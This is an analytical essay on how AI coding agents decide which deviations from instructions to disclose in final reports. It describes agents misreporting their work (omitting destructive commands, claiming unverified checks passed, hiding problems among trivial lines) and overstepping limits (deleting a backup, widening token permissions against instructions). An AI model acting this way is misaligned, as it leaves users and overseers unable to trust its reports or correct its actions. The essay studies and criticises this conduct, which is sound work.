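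Knowing why a deviation matters also helps the agent word its report. If the user would want to check something, the agent should name what to check. If the user would probably want to undo the change, the agent should explain how, or say that it can't be undone. When the agent is unsure whether a departure from explicit instructions matters, it should report the departure, because the user has already shown that they care about that part of the task.

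The companies that build agents give them similar guidance, though in looser terms. In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle on side effects to its Model Spec, the guidelines for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise the principle as "minimize and disclose irreversible actions". The October 2025 edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), counted deleting files and expanding permissions as side effects and warned against "bad surprises". In the latest edition, of 29 October 2026, OpenAI moved this principle from the level that nobody can override to one that users can explicitly override, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The new edition also encourages the model to raise consequences the user may have overlooked, while leaving the decision to the user. In an example about comparing job offers, which Infobae's *ChatGPT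 ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes, the model may rely on preferences the user mentioned earlier if it makes these assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. Similarly, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, though not necessarily fix them, and tell the user if it can't find a proper way to make tests pass. This guidance fits the next-decision test, and both companies clearly want their models to volunteer information. But these passages help more with a deleted backup than with a rounding rule, because they don't explain how minor a point must be before the model can leave it out.

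The test's main weakness is that the agent applies it to its own work. An outside auditor keeps the list of errors in a company's accounts, but an agent keeps its own list. If it deleted the March backup because it thought nobody needed it, it will probably also think the deletion isn't worth mentioning. Both mistakes have the same cause, and asking a better question won't necessarily correct either.

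### Four borderline items

The deleted backup, the wider token permissions and the renamed field all pass the test easily, since most users would want to undo or at least check them. The assumptions and skipped checks are harder to judge.

**The rounding rule.** If the old library rounded half-cents up, rounding them to the nearest even cent lowers a 12.5-cent fee from 13 cents to 12 but leaves a 13.5-cent fee at 14. About half of the fees ending in half a cent would change, each by one cent, so 10,000 such fees would shift the total by around €50. No one would undo an upgrade over that amount, but if the shop compares its records with the bank's, someone may have to explain thousands of one-cent differences. A user who knew this would check the bank's rule before accepting the work. Many shops make such comparisons, so the agent should look up the old library's rule and report the change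 if there was one.

The agent skipped the partner-compatibility tests because they needed a password. This did no damage in itself, so its importance depends on weighing the probability of a problem against the harm it could do, as *Basic* requires. The possible harm is large because the tests exist to find problems that would affect other companies. A problem is also more likely than usual because the agent renamed a field in the interface that the tests cover. The user can easily act on the information by supplying the password and having the agent run the tests. The skipped tests are clearly material, and leaving them out would be worse if the agent also reported that all the other tests had passed, because a reader would take that as evidence that the partners' software still works.

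The agent set failed charges to retry up to three times. If a charge goes through but the reply gets lost, a retry may charge the customer twice. Many payment systems prevent this by giving each charge a unique label, so that the card network can recognise a repeat and ignore it. Few users would act on news of the retries if the shop's system does this, but most would want to undo the change at once if it doesn't. The agent should check the code before deciding whether to report the retries, because an open question takes more of the user's time than an answer.

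Even with the labels in place, the retries can matter more when combined with another of the agent's assumptions, that the shop should wait 30 seconds for the card network to respond. If the network is down and each unanswered attempt counts as a failure, a customer could wait through four attempts, or two minutes, before seeing an error message. A user who would have accepted either setting alone might want to change the combination. The agent would find this only if it considered the two items together, as an auditor would.

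The agent wrote new error messages in English only. This doesn't matter if the shop sells only to English speakers, but if it also has pages in French, the work is unfinished and the user will want the agent to add translations. The agent can't decide whether the omission is material by imagining a reasonable user in general, so the decision depends on what it knows about this shop. Either a folder of French translations in the project or a passing remark by the user about customers in Lyon would be enough to make the omission material.

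Given the facts we have, two of these four items belong in the final report. Whether the other two belong depends on facts the agent could probably find in a few minutes. The three-line report in the payments example was therefore at least two lines too short. People may still disagree about particular items. Marshall thought that materiality required "delicate assessments" of what a reasonable shareholder would infer, and he left most of them to juries.

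### When the user's criteria change

One objection is that the test requires the agent to predict a decision by standards that the user may not have formed yet. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found that people who graded a language model's outputs revised their criteria while grading, because it helped them work out what they wanted. Something similar probably happened to the participants in the aquarium task who disagreed about which day's price to use, since they could hardly have had a view before learning that prices varied.

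The test should take account of what the user has said during the task, as well as the original instructions. Montgomery's doctors knew about her worries because she had told them. Similarly, if a user asks halfway through a task why a receipt doesn't match the bank's figures, that question makes the rounding rule more important. Corrections to previous work count as well. If the user has twice changed an agent's 30-second wait to ten seconds, the agent should expect them to care about it a third time, and ideally should set it to ten seconds itself.

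This reply works less well when the user is away, because the agent then has only the instructions, the project files and any record of earlier sessions. The agent can also read too much into a remark. A user who says "don't bother me with details" while looking at a list of file names hasn't agreed that the agent can leave a deleted backup out of its report.

Users will form some of their criteria only when they read the final report. A user might not think about French customers until they see a line about error messages, and might then want to know about every other piece of text the agent wrote. The agent can't anticipate all of these criteria, so the user needs an easy way to find the items the agent left out.

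## Weighing an omission against the reader's time

An agent applies the next-decision test to one deviation at a time, but the user has only a few minutes to read the whole final report. If the user stops before the end, including a deviation that barely passes the test may do more harm than good, because it takes up time they could have spent on later lines. The arithmetic for comparing the harm with the benefit is simple, but nobody really knows several of the numbers it requires.

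### What a line is worth

Reporting a deviation pays off only if the user notices the line, acts on it and avoids some loss by acting. The expected value of a line is therefore a product:

value = chance that the user notices it × chance that the user then acts × loss avoided by acting

Suppose a user who noticed the widened token in the payments example would narrow it 80% of the time, and that narrowing it would avoid an expected loss of €250. The line reporting the token is worth €200 if the user is certain to notice it, and €50 if there is a 25% chance they will.

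The loss that a report avoids can be much smaller than the loss already suffered. If the March backup is gone for good, reporting the deletion can only help the user protect what remains, for example by making a new backup before the next accident. Taken literally, the formula gives no value to reporting a disaster that nobody can do anything about. That would be a bad rule for an agent, because the user may still want to stop trusting it with databases or may have to tell someone else about the loss. It is hard to put a value on these decisions, so the formula will tend to undervalue bad news that comes too late to prevent the loss.

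A line also takes time to read and draws attention away from other lines. The reading time is usually short. If an hour of the user's time is worth €60, a line that takes five seconds to read costs about eight cents, while one that prompts a one-minute check costs a euro.

One way to set a penalty for reading time is to ask users how many words they are willing to read per message, as in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). A message within that limit has no penalty, and the penalty for a longer one rises in proportion to the excess. This method is easy to apply, but it penalizes useful and useless words equally.

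*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) studied the questions that agents put to simulated customers, and had two annotators judge which of two conversations was more tiring. When both contained the same number of questions, the one whose questions were less worthwhile was judged more tiring about 74% of the time. The number of words in the questions predicted the annotators' choice only 57% of the time. The conversations were similar in length, so the comparison could not have shown much effect of length, but it does suggest that pointless items are tiring in themselves.

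The attention a line takes from the rest of the report is harder to calculate. An agent can't do it by looking at the new line alone, because it has to add up the loss for every other line, which is the drop in the chance that the user notices that line times what the line is worth if noticed. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) prove something similar in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* for several agents that share one human. Which question the human should answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so no ranking that scores each agent separately is always best. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible, but the method was given probabilities and costs that a real system would have to estimate.

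### Forty lines or three

Suppose each of the three serious items in the payments example is worth 200 if the user notices it, and each of the other 37 is worth 1. These figures are invented, and 1 is too low for the skipped partner tests. Suppose also that the user takes in ten lines at random, however long the report is. This leaves out reading time for now.

The 40 items are worth 3 × 200 + 37 × 1 = 637. A user who takes in ten of the 40 lines has a 0.25 chance of noticing each one, so the full list yields 0.25 × 637, or about 159. A report that flags only the three serious items yields 600, because the user has room for all of them. An agent that chose badly would get less than 600, but since 159 is about 27% of 600, it would still do better than the full list unless it missed more than about 73% of the serious items.

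Dilution accounts for nearly all of this difference. The best report for this user would have ten lines, the three serious items and any seven others, and would yield 607. If the agent adds an eleventh line worth 1, the user takes in only ten of the eleven, and the yield falls to 608 × 10/11, or about 553. The added line costs eight cents to read but lowers the report's value by about 54. If the user reads at random, adding a line to a report that is already longer than they can take in improves it only if the new line is worth more than the average of the existing lines.

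Below that limit, leaving things out gains almost nothing. Suppose the skipped partner tests and the new rounding rule are worth 50 each. A five-line report that includes them yields 700, while the three-line report still yields 600. The shorter report is worse because the user could have taken in both extra lines.

The results change for a patient user who takes in everything. The full list then yields 637, a perfect choice of three items yields 600, and an agent that misses 10% of the serious items yields 540. This user's attention isn't scarce, so each omission is a pure loss. Which report is better therefore depends on how many lines the user takes in and how often the agent misses a serious item.

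| Serious items the agent misses | Lines of the full list the user must take in for it to be better |
|---|---|
| None | 38 |
| 10% | 34 |
| 30% | 27 |
| 50% | 19 |
| 70% | 12 |

Nobody has measured how many lines users of agents take in, and ten is a guess. But the developers who told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they skimmed summaries probably did not take in 34 of 40 lines.

Both calculations assume the full list is in no useful order. If the agent puts the serious items first and the hurried user reads from the top, the first ten lines yield 607, slightly more than the three-line report. If the agent ranks 10% of the serious items too low, those lines yield about 547, compared with 540 if it had left those items out. Sorting removes most of the hurried user's disadvantage, and a patient user gets all 637 however the list is sorted.

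This result assumes that users read the report and start at the top. If even two users in a hundred close it when they see forty lines, the sorted list yields about 595 on average and loses its small advantage. Sorting also requires the same judgement as flagging. An agent that thinks the deleted backup is trivial will put it near the bottom, where a hurried user won't see it, though someone who looks for it can still find it.

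### Readers who choose what to ignore

Real users look for the lines that matter to them rather than picking ten at random. Economists have a theory of how people do this when they can't take in everything. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled a person's actions as depending on the world only through a channel of limited capacity. He measured that capacity in bits, as engineers do. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

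The inattention is called "rational" because people are assumed to use this capacity well. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) describes the hypothesis this way: decision-makers have an imperfect picture of the world, but it is the most useful one their capacity allows for the decision they face. They are limited by their own attention, so a shop manager who rarely changes prices may have all the sales figures on the desk and still sensibly ignore most of them.

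Some valuable information takes very few bits to convey. If an agent destroys something irreplaceable in one task out of a hundred, learning whether it has done so this time takes only about 0.08 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no. A user who could divide their attention optimally would check for this every time and skip the file names. The user of the 40-line report can't do that, because they have to read line 14 to find out whether it is about a deleted backup. Stating in a heading whether anything was deleted would let the user check without reading every line.

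Users can direct their attention only if they can tell the lines apart before reading them. The theory therefore explains why they read an unsorted list almost at random, but it does not support the assumption that they read at random in general.

### When a well-meaning sender should withhold information

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, show that giving readers everything can lead to worse decisions, even when readers are free to ignore whatever they like. They prove that full information is always the best policy if and only if the reader faces a single issue. With more than one, the sender should sometimes hold something back so that the reader pays attention to the rest.

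A single issue here means that the world can be in only two states, such as "the upgrade works" and "the upgrade is broken". All information then bears on the same question, and the reader can only learn more or less about it. With three or more states, the reader also chooses which differences to learn about, and may not choose the ones the sender would prefer. The payments example has far more than two states, since the backup, the token and the renamed field alone can combine in eight ways.

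In the model, the sender wants the reader to make good decisions but doesn't count the effort this takes. The sender moves first by choosing a rule for what to reveal. The reader knows the rule and can ignore any of the information it provides.

In *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), the same three economists give the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam. The answer to each question is true, false or uncertain, represented by 1, −1 and 0. The student can answer with any number from −1 to 1 and loses points equal to the square of its distance from the correct number. Mistaking true for false therefore loses four times as many points as mistaking true for uncertain, although both distinctions take the same attention to learn. When attention takes little effort, the teacher should reveal every answer, because the student will learn them all. When it takes more effort, the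 student stops learning the finer distinction, and the teacher can get a better result by removing it.

Suppose the three answers are equally common and the model's cost of attention is 1. A student with access to all the answers then learns only whether each question leans true or leans false. Uncertain questions end up in both groups, so the student answers ⅔ or −⅔, and the average squared error is 0.22. If the teacher instead labels every uncertain question as true, and the student knows this, the student answers −1 to questions labelled false and ½ to those labelled true, and the average squared error falls to 0.17. The paper does not work out this case, but these figures follow from the model's formulas. If the cost of attention were 0.5 or less, the teacher would do best to reveal everything, and if it were above 2, the student would ignore everything.

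The student scores better but is worse off once effort counts, because the effort of attention rises from 0.22 to 0.33, twice as much as the error falls. This must be so because a student given every answer could have chosen to learn only what the teacher's labels reveal, and preferred not to. A sender who fully counted the reader's effort would therefore never have a reason to withhold information from a reader who could ignore anything at will.

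The hurried user of the payments report, by contrast, is willing to read the three serious lines but can't find them among the others. Better sorting would solve this without withholding anything. Withholding in the economists' sense is for users who could find everything but don't want to make the effort. An agent that does it overrides the user's own view of what the effort is worth. That may be justified when the user's mistakes would hurt other people, such as the shop's customers, but it is harder to justify when users would bear the loss themselves and have said they want the details.

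UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* models another sender whose aims match the reader's. This sender leaves out detail where the stakes are highest. It gives a clear recommendation when the right action is obvious, and full information in less extreme cases, so the reader has a reason to look closely at the cases that call for thought. In the payments example, the agent would still tell the user to narrow the token now, but in one sentence and without explanation. It would discuss the rounding rule at more length, because the right choice there depends on the bank.

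All of this assumes that the agent has good intentions. *Attention Manipulation* (2017) considers a firm that must disclose the bad features of its product but would prefer that nobody notice them. The firm can comply by disclosing them among a lot of irrelevant information, so a disclosure rule may achieve nothing. An agent trained to get its work accepted would have a similar incentive, and could use the 40-line report to hide problems with its work.

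### Interrupting now or waiting for the final report

Some news loses its value before the final report arrives. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013) describes a way to decide when a computer should interrupt someone. It weighs the expected harm of interrupting the user now against the expected harm of letting the user find out later. This calculation suits agents well, though the work is older than its date suggests, since its prototypes ran with Microsoft Outlook 2000.

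The harm of an interruption depends on what the user is doing, which the computer can only infer. Horvitz and colleagues used the calendar, keyboard activity and the sound in the room to estimate the probability of each activity, then averaged the harm of interrupting each one, weighted by these probabilities. The harm of waiting is the loss per minute of delay times the number of minutes until the user would have looked anyway. If waiting does more harm than interrupting, the computer should send the alert.

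Suppose the agent deletes the March backup ten minutes into an hour of work, and the hosting company may overwrite its copy at any time. Each minute of delay costs an expected €3, and the user won't read the final report for another 50 minutes, so waiting costs an expected €150. An interruption costs €20 if the user is in a meeting and €5 if the user is answering email. If these are equally likely, interrupting costs an expected €12.50, so the agent should interrupt.

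The renamed field is just as important but can wait, because it does no harm until someone releases the upgrade, and the user will read the final report before then. The wider token permissions might cost ten cents a minute, or €5 over the 50 minutes, which doesn't justify an interruption on its own. But the agent is already going to interrupt the user about the backup. Mentioning the permissions in the same message might raise the cost of the interruption from €12.50 to €14, and spending €1.50 to avoid a €5 loss is worthwhile. The paper includes this kind of grouping and lets the cost of an alert grow with the amount of information in it. It also warns that adding up the values of separate messages may overstate the total when the messages are related.

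The prototypes estimated urgency from features such as the sender, the number of recipients and phrases like "as soon as possible". One author scored 200 of their own emails by hand, and those scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the program's. This is a good result, but it comes from one person's mail over three days and doesn't show whether the interruptions were worth making.

Some people don't mind interruptions at work, while others find them very disruptive, according to *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of the field. *Coordinates* (2013) describes a system called Coordinate that accounted for this by letting users put a dollar value on being interrupted in different situations. An agent could ask its user for these values once and reuse them.

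### If the estimates are badly wrong

The main objection to these calculations is that an agent can't estimate the quantities in them. It doesn't know how likely the user is to act, how much a renamed field would cost the shop's partners, or how many lines the user will read. Multiplying three guesses produces a number that looks precise but may be worthless.

The nearest case that researchers have tested is agents' questions to users, and the evidence is mixed. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), agents weighed the expected gain from asking a question against the effort of answering it. In tasks that included medical diagnosis and booking flights, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. Zhang and colleagues adapted the method for eight language models doing customer-service tasks, with less success. On a 100-point scale, the burden on the user averaged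 29.5 when the models could ask freely, 30.7 when they had to estimate the value of each question first, and 13.7 when they were limited to one, two or three questions.

The limit lowered the average task score from 49.4 to 44.7, while the estimates lowered it only to 47.4. But the estimates also did badly when the number of questions was the same. In a further test, three of the models asked questions that a language model judged less valuable when they used estimates under a limit than when they had the limit alone. They also did worse at the tasks for the same burden. So the estimates were probably the problem, and a better threshold would not have fixed it.

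Zhang and colleagues got better results with a review that used no numbers. Before asking a question, the model checked whether the user had already answered it or whether the answer was available elsewhere. This cut the burden by a further 13% with little loss in the task score, but it worked only when the model had a record of what the user had said earlier. The users were simulated and the study was about questions, so we can't conclude from it that agents would misjudge the lines of a report to the same extent, though it is still a good reason not to trust an agent's estimate to the nearest euro.

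Some decisions don't need accurate estimates. The table below recalculates the payments example with one or more of the figures wrong by a factor of ten. The user takes in ten random lines except where noted, and the three-line report contains all the serious items.

| What changes | Three lines | Full unsorted list |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 159 |
| Serious items are worth 20 each | 60 | 24 |
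| Serious items are worth 2,000 each | 6,000 | 1,509 |
| Minor items are worth 10 each | 600 | 243 |
| The user takes in only one line | 200 | 16 |
| The user takes in every line | 600 | 637 |
| Serious items are worth 20 and minor ones 10 | 60 | 108 |

Flagging the serious items is still worthwhile if the estimated value of either kind of item is off by a factor of ten. It breaks even when serious items are worth a little over four times as much as minor ones. If serious items are worth a tenth of their estimated value and minor items are worth ten times theirs, serious items are worth only twice as much as minor ones, and flagging them is no longer worthwhile.

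Flagging also fails when the user reads everything, but that mistake loses much less than the opposite one. An agent that sends three lines to a patient user loses 37 out of 637, while one that sends the full unsorted list to a hurried user loses 441 out of 600. Even if the agent misses 10% of the serious items, the full list is better only when the user is at least 80% likely to read all of it.

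The most important estimate to get right is the agent's own miss rate. If the agent assumes it misses 10% of serious items but actually misses all of them, the three-line report contains nothing of value. Someone else has to measure the rate, because the agent doesn't know which serious items it has failed to recognise.

Some decisions about single items also hold up when the estimates are wrong, and others don't. If the agent's estimates may be ten times too high or too low, the deleted backup, which it values at 200, is worth between 20 and 2,000, and the file names, which it values at 1, are worth between 0.1 and 10. These ranges don't overlap, so the backup still belongs above the file names. Items valued at 20 and 50 could easily be in the wrong order, so fine rankings in the middle of a report are mostly noise. Interrupting the user about the backup is still right, though barely, if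 the agent overestimated the loss per minute tenfold, because waiting would cost €15 and interrupting €12.50. But the decision not to interrupt about the token alone would be wrong if the loss were ten times larger than estimated, because it would then come to €50.

The agent could misjudge the chance that the user needs to act by more than a factor of ten. If it deleted the March backup because it thought nobody needed it, it would also put that chance close to zero, which could be wrong by a factor of hundreds. A trigger that requires the agent to report deletions would avoid this estimate, because the agent would only have to recognise that it had deleted something.

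## Tiering schemes, from listing everything to flagging only serious changes

With a trigger, the agent doesn't have to make an estimate that it would probably get wrong. But few of the deviations in an hour's work will activate a trigger, so the agent also needs a rule for the rest. A tiering scheme is a rule for sorting deviations into tiers, where the agent reports all the deviations in a tier in the same place and with the same prominence. Published prompts and papers contain versions of four such schemes. Several govern the questions an agent asks before it starts work, so they need some adapting for a final report.

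### Four schemes

The simplest scheme has one tier, in which the agent lists every deviation. GitHub's Spec Kit, a set of templates for writing a software specification with an agent's help, treats assumptions this way. The kit includes a specification template (Microsoft, 2025), and one user's copy of it, *spec template*, requires the agent to mark every assumption it would need to make. For example, if a request mentions a login system but not how people should log in, the agent must mark the gap instead of guessing.

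An exhaustive list suits an agent whose judgement nobody trusts yet, because the agent can't leave out a deviation that seems trivial, though it can still miss one it didn't notice. By default, agents report far less. In the 5,851 real coding sessions studied in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, agents' reports on their work mentioned about one action in eleven. Most of the actions were presumably not deviations, but the reports mentioned much the same share whether or not the session later needed human correction.

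Under the second scheme, the agent reports only deviations that are irreversible, affect security or break a requirement. skills.sh's *clarification phase*, a set of instructions that people can add to a coding agent, has a similar list for questions. The agent must always ask about the limits of the task, about security and privacy, and about breaking changes, which stop other software from working. Reports under this scheme are short, and the agent only has to recognise what it did, without assigning it a value. Outsiders can also check part of the result automatically. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test that compares a coding agent's final message with its command log and counts the runs in which the agent used a destructive command but never mentioned it. The drawback is that users can't tell whether there were any other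 deviations.

The third scheme is a layered report, with serious items first, assumptions next, and the rest as a count that links to the trace. Readers can stop after the serious items if they are in a hurry, or open the trace if they distrust the sorting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to one of its coding models, includes a prompt that asks the Codex agent to follow a similar order when it reviews code. The agent should list bugs and risks first, in order of severity, then open questions and assumptions, then a summary of the changes. If it finds no problems, it has to say so and mention any gaps in testing.

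If the link opened a raw log, the user would be back to the long traces that people skim. *Atlas* (2026), a paper on displaying long agent runs, recommends a branching diagram of the directions an agent pursued, rejected and deferred, with links to the results that each choice affected. A user wondering about the rounding rule in the payments example could then see which other rule the agent had considered and which files depend on the choice.

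In the fourth scheme, the agent ranks its deviations by its own estimate of their importance. OpenAI's instructions for Codex's ordinary final messages take this approach, calling for lists of four to six bullets "ordered by importance" and leaving the model to decide what is important. This scheme is the most flexible. For example, a model that has seen the shop's bookkeeping script might put the rounding rule near the top, even though no general rule mentions rounding.

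It is also the scheme most exposed to the agent's own mistakes. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (2026) points out that an agent's stated confidence can't replace evidence, and that a small local choice may affect a whole system. Models may also rate too many facts as important. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model rate facts about coding agents' work on three levels, reserving the highest for facts whose absence could change the user's instructions or judgement. Of the facts it rated above trivial, 56.7% got the highest level. Nobody checked those ratings against human judgement, so they may be right, but a top tier holding more than half of the non-trivial facts gives a hurried reader little help.

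### Defining the triggers

A deviation is irreversible if the user can't restore the earlier state, or can do so only before some deadline or with considerable effort or expense. It is security-relevant if it changes who or what can read data, change it or run code, or if it weakens a check on any of these. It breaks a requirement if the work, or the way the agent did it, departs from something the user asked for or from a rule in the project files. The deleted backup, the wider token permissions and the renamed field clearly fit these definitions, but other cases are harder to classify.

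Deleting a file that has a backup is reversible only if the backup is recent, complete and safe from whatever destroyed the original. At PocketOS, the backups disappeared along with the database. The agent should check the backup before relying on it, and treat the deletion as irreversible if it can't check. If the hosting company keeps the backup for seven days, the agent should still flag the deletion, because the user has to restore the file before the backup expires. The agent doesn't need to flag the deletion of a temporary file it created an hour earlier.

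An agent can't recall an email once it has sent it. Sending an email is a deviation if the user didn't ask for it, but a requested email can also contain deviations, such as a promised release date when the user only asked the agent to tell partners about the upgrade. The agent can't undo that promise either. An unsent draft is easy to delete, so it can go in a lower tier. Anthropic warns users that its Claude Fable 5 model occasionally drafts emails nobody asked for and makes precautionary backup branches, which are separate copies of a project's code. Neither would set off a trigger unless, for example, the agent put the copy somewhere public.

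A new software dependency is ready-made code that the project now relies on. The user can usually remove it, so adding it is reversible. But it runs with the same access as the rest of the program, and even a package that only the tests need may run on a computer that holds passwords. The security trigger should therefore fire for every package the agent chose to add. One package often brings in dozens of others, and listing each one would overload the tier, so the agent should name the package it chose and say how many came with it. The new version of the payments library isn't a deviation, since the user asked for it.

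The hardest case is a requirement that the agent met literally but not in purpose, because recognising it takes more judgement than noticing a deletion. Suppose the agent had kept the field `amount` in the public interface but filled it with cents where it used to hold euros. The interface would look unchanged, but partners' software would read a €12 charge as €1,200. The trigger should fire, because the user wanted the interface left alone so that this software would keep working. The agent can ask itself whether the user would accept the result after seeing how the agent had produced it.

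Blatant cases may be uncommon. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* tested 14 agent set-ups on coding tasks with a shortcut that looked finished but would fail a hidden check. In 12 runs, most of them never took the shortcut while reporting the job as done. They differed more when the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave in without mentioning the contradiction in all six replies, while Claude Code and three other set-ups never did. When two requirements conflict, the agent has to break one of them, and the user needs to know which one.

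The agent also can't detect a breach of a requirement it never saw. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 tasks, each in a complete version and in versions with vague or missing information. When the gaps concerned what the agent was allowed to do, the task completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that kept to the intended rules fell by 73.0 points. In many of these runs, a user would have received finished work and a report with nothing in the requirements line.

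### When an assumption changes the result

Even if the agent knows all the rules, the three triggers miss some errors. In the aquarium task, the agent guessed the price of a youth ticket and got the savings wrong. The guess didn't destroy anything, give anyone access to anything or break an instruction, so an exceptions-only report would have presented the wrong answer without a warning.

A fourth trigger could cover such cases by firing when the agent filled a gap with its own choice and another reasonable choice would noticeably change the result the user asked for. openkash's *Clarification Taxonomy*, another set of instructions for coding agents, has a similar rule for when to ask questions. The agent asks about an ambiguity only if the answer would materially change the software or its tests, there is no reasonable default, and the possible readings have very different consequences.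 Otherwise, the agent makes an informed guess and records it as an assumption.

The condition about a reasonable default would defeat the purpose of a trigger, because an agent that has just chosen a default will nearly always think it's reasonable. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* warns that when instructions are vague, Claude often follows industry best practice that may not fit the task. Such a default would look reasonable to anyone who didn't know the task well, including the agent.

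The agent can apply the fourth trigger by trying another plausible value and checking whether its conclusion changes. Suppose it compares a €180 family museum pass with day tickets for four visits by two adults, at €15 each, and one child. It can't find the child's price, assumes €10, and concludes that day tickets are cheaper at €160. If a child's ticket costs more than €15, the pass is cheaper. The agent can work this out in one step and report that it assumed €10 and that the family should buy the pass if the price is above €15. The family can then check the price with a phone call.

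Swapping values has an advantage over asking how likely the guess is to be wrong, because the agent is a poor judge of its own guesses but can usually redo a sum. The trigger needs a margin, though. If the family had asked exactly how much they would save, a guess that was off by ten cents would change the answer by an amount nobody cares about. For software, someone also has to decide what counts as the result. All seven assumptions in the payments example affect how the software behaves, and if they all set off the trigger, the top tier grows from three items to ten. If the trigger covers only the amounts customers pay, the rounding rule is the clearest case.

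No trigger will catch a choice the agent didn't notice making, such as leaving a box on a website unticked.

### Sorting the forty deviations

These rules fit together in a procedure that an agent can follow before it writes its final report:

1. Collect the deviations from the trace.
2. Put every deviation that sets off a trigger in the top tier.
3. Apply the next-decision test to the others, and put those that pass in the second tier.
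4. Group items that affect the same thing, and give the group the tier of its most serious member.
5. If in doubt about an item, move it up one tier.
6. List the checks that the agent skipped or couldn't finish, and count whatever is left.

The first step matters because agents can supply much more information than they include in their reports. Xu and colleagues prepared 4,799 questions about 37 coding tasks, such as what had failed and what risks remained. The agents answered 93.6% correctly when asked directly, while a model that had read only their reports answered 52.0% correctly. In one task, the agent had found that with certain settings, a user who changed a password and then opened the site on another device could get a server error instead of being logged out normally. Its reports did not explain when this would happen. The comparison suggests that agents can usually provide the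 missing information, although the readers were models and the researchers kept only questions that the full record could help to answer.

Grouping can raise an item's tier, because two harmless settings may have a serious combined effect. A group takes at least the tier of its most serious member, so that grouping doesn't hide a serious item. The fifth step moves doubtful items up by only one tier, because an uncertain agent would soon fill the top tier if every doubtful item went there.

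Suppose the agent in the payments example finds that the old library rounded half-cents up and recorded times in local time, and that every charge has a unique label, which makes retries safe. All the programs that send charges supply a currency code, and the shop's pages are all in English. The agent can't find out whether another program sends reminders about unpaid orders. Its report could then read as follows.

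1. Deleted the March backup to free disk space, although you asked me to leave stored data alone. I found no other copy; the hosting company may have one.
2. Widened the access token so that it can issue refunds as well as read payments. Narrow it if you don't need this.
3. Renamed the public field `amount` to `amount_minor`, although you asked for no changes to the interface. Partners' software will fail until you restore the name.
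4. Half-cents now round to the nearest even cent; they used to round up. Check this against the bank's rule.
5. Assumed a 30-second wait and three retries, so a customer may wait two minutes for an error message.
6. Assumed universal time for new payments. Older records use local time.
7. Treated pending payments as unpaid. I don't know whether this will prompt reminders to customers.
8. Not checked: partner compatibility, because the tests need a password.
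9. Not checked: refunds, because the bank's trial server did not respond.
10. Made 30 other choices, 28 of them about names and formatting. The full list is in the trace.

Lines 1 to 4 are the top tier. The rounding rule appears only because of the fourth trigger. The retries and the waiting time share a line. The agent moved the pending payments up from the count because it was in doubt.

The next table compares this scheme with the others. The exceptions-only report uses the original three triggers. The ranked list has six lines, to fit OpenAI's limit, and comes from an agent that still treats the March backup as unneeded.

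| Deviation | Full list | Exceptions only | Layered report | Model's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted backup | Line 14 | Line 1 | Line 1 | Missing |
| Wider token permissions | Line 30 | Line 2 | Line 2 | Line 2 |
| Renamed public field | Line 23 | Line 3 | Line 3 | Line 1 |
| Rounding rule | Line 17 | Missing | Line 4 | Line 5 |
| Waiting time | Line 6 | Missing | Line 5 | Missing |
| Retries | Line 20 | Missing | Line 5 | Line 4 |
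| Universal time | Line 26 | Missing | Line 6 | Missing |
| Pending payments | Line 32 | Missing | Line 7 | Missing |
| Skipped partner tests | Line 27 | Missing | Line 8 | Line 3 |
| Skipped refund test | Line 35 | Missing | Line 9 | Line 6 |
| Currency default and English-only messages | Lines 11 and 37 | Missing | In the count | Missing |
| 28 names and formatting choices | The other 28 lines | Missing | In the count | Missing |
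| Value to a user who takes in ten lines | 184 | 600 | 705 | 502 |

The last row uses the invented values from the earlier calculation: 200 for each serious item, 50 each for the rounding rule and the skipped partner tests, and 1 for anything else. The count has a value of 0, and the user is assumed to read the full list at random. Adding the fourth trigger to the exceptions-only report would raise its value to 650, but the user still wouldn't learn about the skipped partner tests.

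The layered report scores 600 for a user who reads only the first three lines, the same as the exceptions-only report. It loses its lead over the exceptions-only report if its length makes about 15% of the users who would read a three-line message ignore a ten-line one. If the agent had judged the deleted backup correctly and listed it in place of one of the minor items, the ranked list would have scored 701, almost as much as the layered report.

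The wording of each line matters as well as its placement. Xu and colleagues took facts that a report mentioned too briefly for readers to answer questions about them. Mentioning a fact again made no detectable difference, but adding the supporting evidence raised readers' scores by 18.9 percentage points over the mention alone. Some of that gain is unsurprising, because the researchers could see the right answers when they chose the evidence. The result is still a reason for an agent to write "Partners' software will fail until you restore the name" instead of "Updated the interface".

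The same goes for checks. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tested the start-up of a plug-in with a stand-in for the real client program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plug-in would start normally, but the user's next attempt to start it hung. A better report would have given the test result and listed the real start-up as not yet checked. Anthropic suggests that users instruct Fable 5 to state which steps it skipped and what it hasn't verified.

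### Asking first or reporting afterwards

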